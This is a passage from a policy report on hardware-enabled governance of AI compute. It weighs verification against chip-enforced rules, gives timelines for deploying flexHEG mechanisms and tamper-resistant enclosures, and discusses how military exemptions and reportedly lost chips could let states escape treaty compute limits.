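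Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement based on verification to be more stable than one in which the chips themselves enforce the rules. Under verification, a state that detects a violation can respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. If the chips enforce the rules and one state secretly finds a way around them, its rival's chips remain restricted, so the violator may build up a much longer lead. However, only rules enforced by the chips would bind a non-member that buys them, even though they could make the agreement between the great powers more fragile.

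### Whether the hardware can arrive in time

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware-related ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on compute. Ordinary inspections and export controls are ready to use, while some other methods are still speculative. FlexHEG still needs research, and nobody has built it or tested it against a physical attack. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most are generally the least mature.

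On-chip mechanisms of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari takes these figures from a 2024 report that Aarne co-wrote, so they are not an independent check on the flexHEG study. If leading chipmakers started development at the beginning of 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread enough sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

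The plan also depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips. Otherwise, they could lose customers to a competitor that leaves the hardware out. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, this concentration ends around 2032, and in the optimistic one, around 2036. All the schedules would finish between those dates, the fastest just after the earlier one and the slowest about a year before the later one.

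These dates are rough, and the time available varies by country. China already makes enough chips to exceed several of the proposed limits, so hardware in imported chips might come too late to enforce those limits there. Most other countries have no real alternative to American designs, and Huawei may have little to sell them before about 2030.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that replacing the old chips in frontier development would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years is too long for hardware built into the chip to meet their 2027 goal. Rapid sales growth might shorten the replacement period, but older chips without the hardware would still work.

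Chipmakers could save time by modifying parts they already use. The network card that connects a group of chips to the rest of the data centre is a promising candidate, because chips in different groups communicate through it when they train a model together. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia systems. New firmware or software could be ready even sooner, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that software on existing chips would be secure against a sophisticated owner with unlimited physical access, such as a hostile government.

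Some of the physical protection already exists in other products. In November 2026 AMD introduced versions of its Versal chips with a second layer of silicon that covers the back of the main chip. Sugue (2026) reports in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* that the chip won't start if someone removes or tampers with that layer. AMD is aiming these chips at defence, infrastructure and finance customers, and they are not the accelerators that train large models. An enclosure for accelerators would have to let out far more heat without giving an attacker a way in.

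Ansari argues that the enclosure doesn't need to be unbreakable. It could be enough that an attack leaves marks for someone to find later, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. That standard is sensible for members, who have agreed to inspections. If a non-member keeps inspectors out, nobody will see the marks, so binding non-members requires a chip that disables itself when attacked, which is more difficult to build.

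### Military data centres

Even with universal membership, members might exempt their own armed forces from inspection. Such exemptions have precedents. The standard IAEA safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for some military uses, such as submarine reactors, as long as the state doesn't use it to make weapons. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use only for military purposes.

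Even a small exemption could cover a lot of compute. If the United States' 72 per cent share applies to the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten counted, the country had roughly 14.5 million at the end of 2025. One per cent of that is 145,000, enough to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in under seven months. The United States, or any other member with a large enough exempt site, could do this and remain in good standing.

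FlexHEGs might make some exemptions unnecessary. Aarne and Petrie imagine a military data centre cut off from the outside world except for short signed statements that its work had complied with the rules. An army could then prove that it had trained no model above the limit, without revealing what its models do. It would still have to admit that the site existed and trust the hardware with its secrets. That trust would be difficult when a rival may have designed part of the hardware.

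Weapons are harder to check than data centres. A chip in a drone can't easily detect whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs. Even if the chip required human approval for every strike, the army might replace it with an unrestricted chip when a war began. Aarne and Petrie have no solution to this and regard the use of flexHEGs in weapons as speculative.

A government could also hide a military project by reporting some of its chips as lost. If chips sometimes go missing for innocent reasons, other members can't easily prove that the government is lying. Aarne and Petrie suggest chips that need a regularly renewed licence to operate, so that the authorities could refuse to renew the licences of any that disappear. The missing chips would then stop working, unless the government had bypassed the hardware.

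A treaty might make exemptions safer by limiting the number of chips at each exempt site. Inspectors could count the chips as they arrive without seeing what they compute. A site with 1,000 H100s would take 79 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The limit would have to apply to all of a country's exempt sites together, or its armed forces could divide one large training run among several of them.
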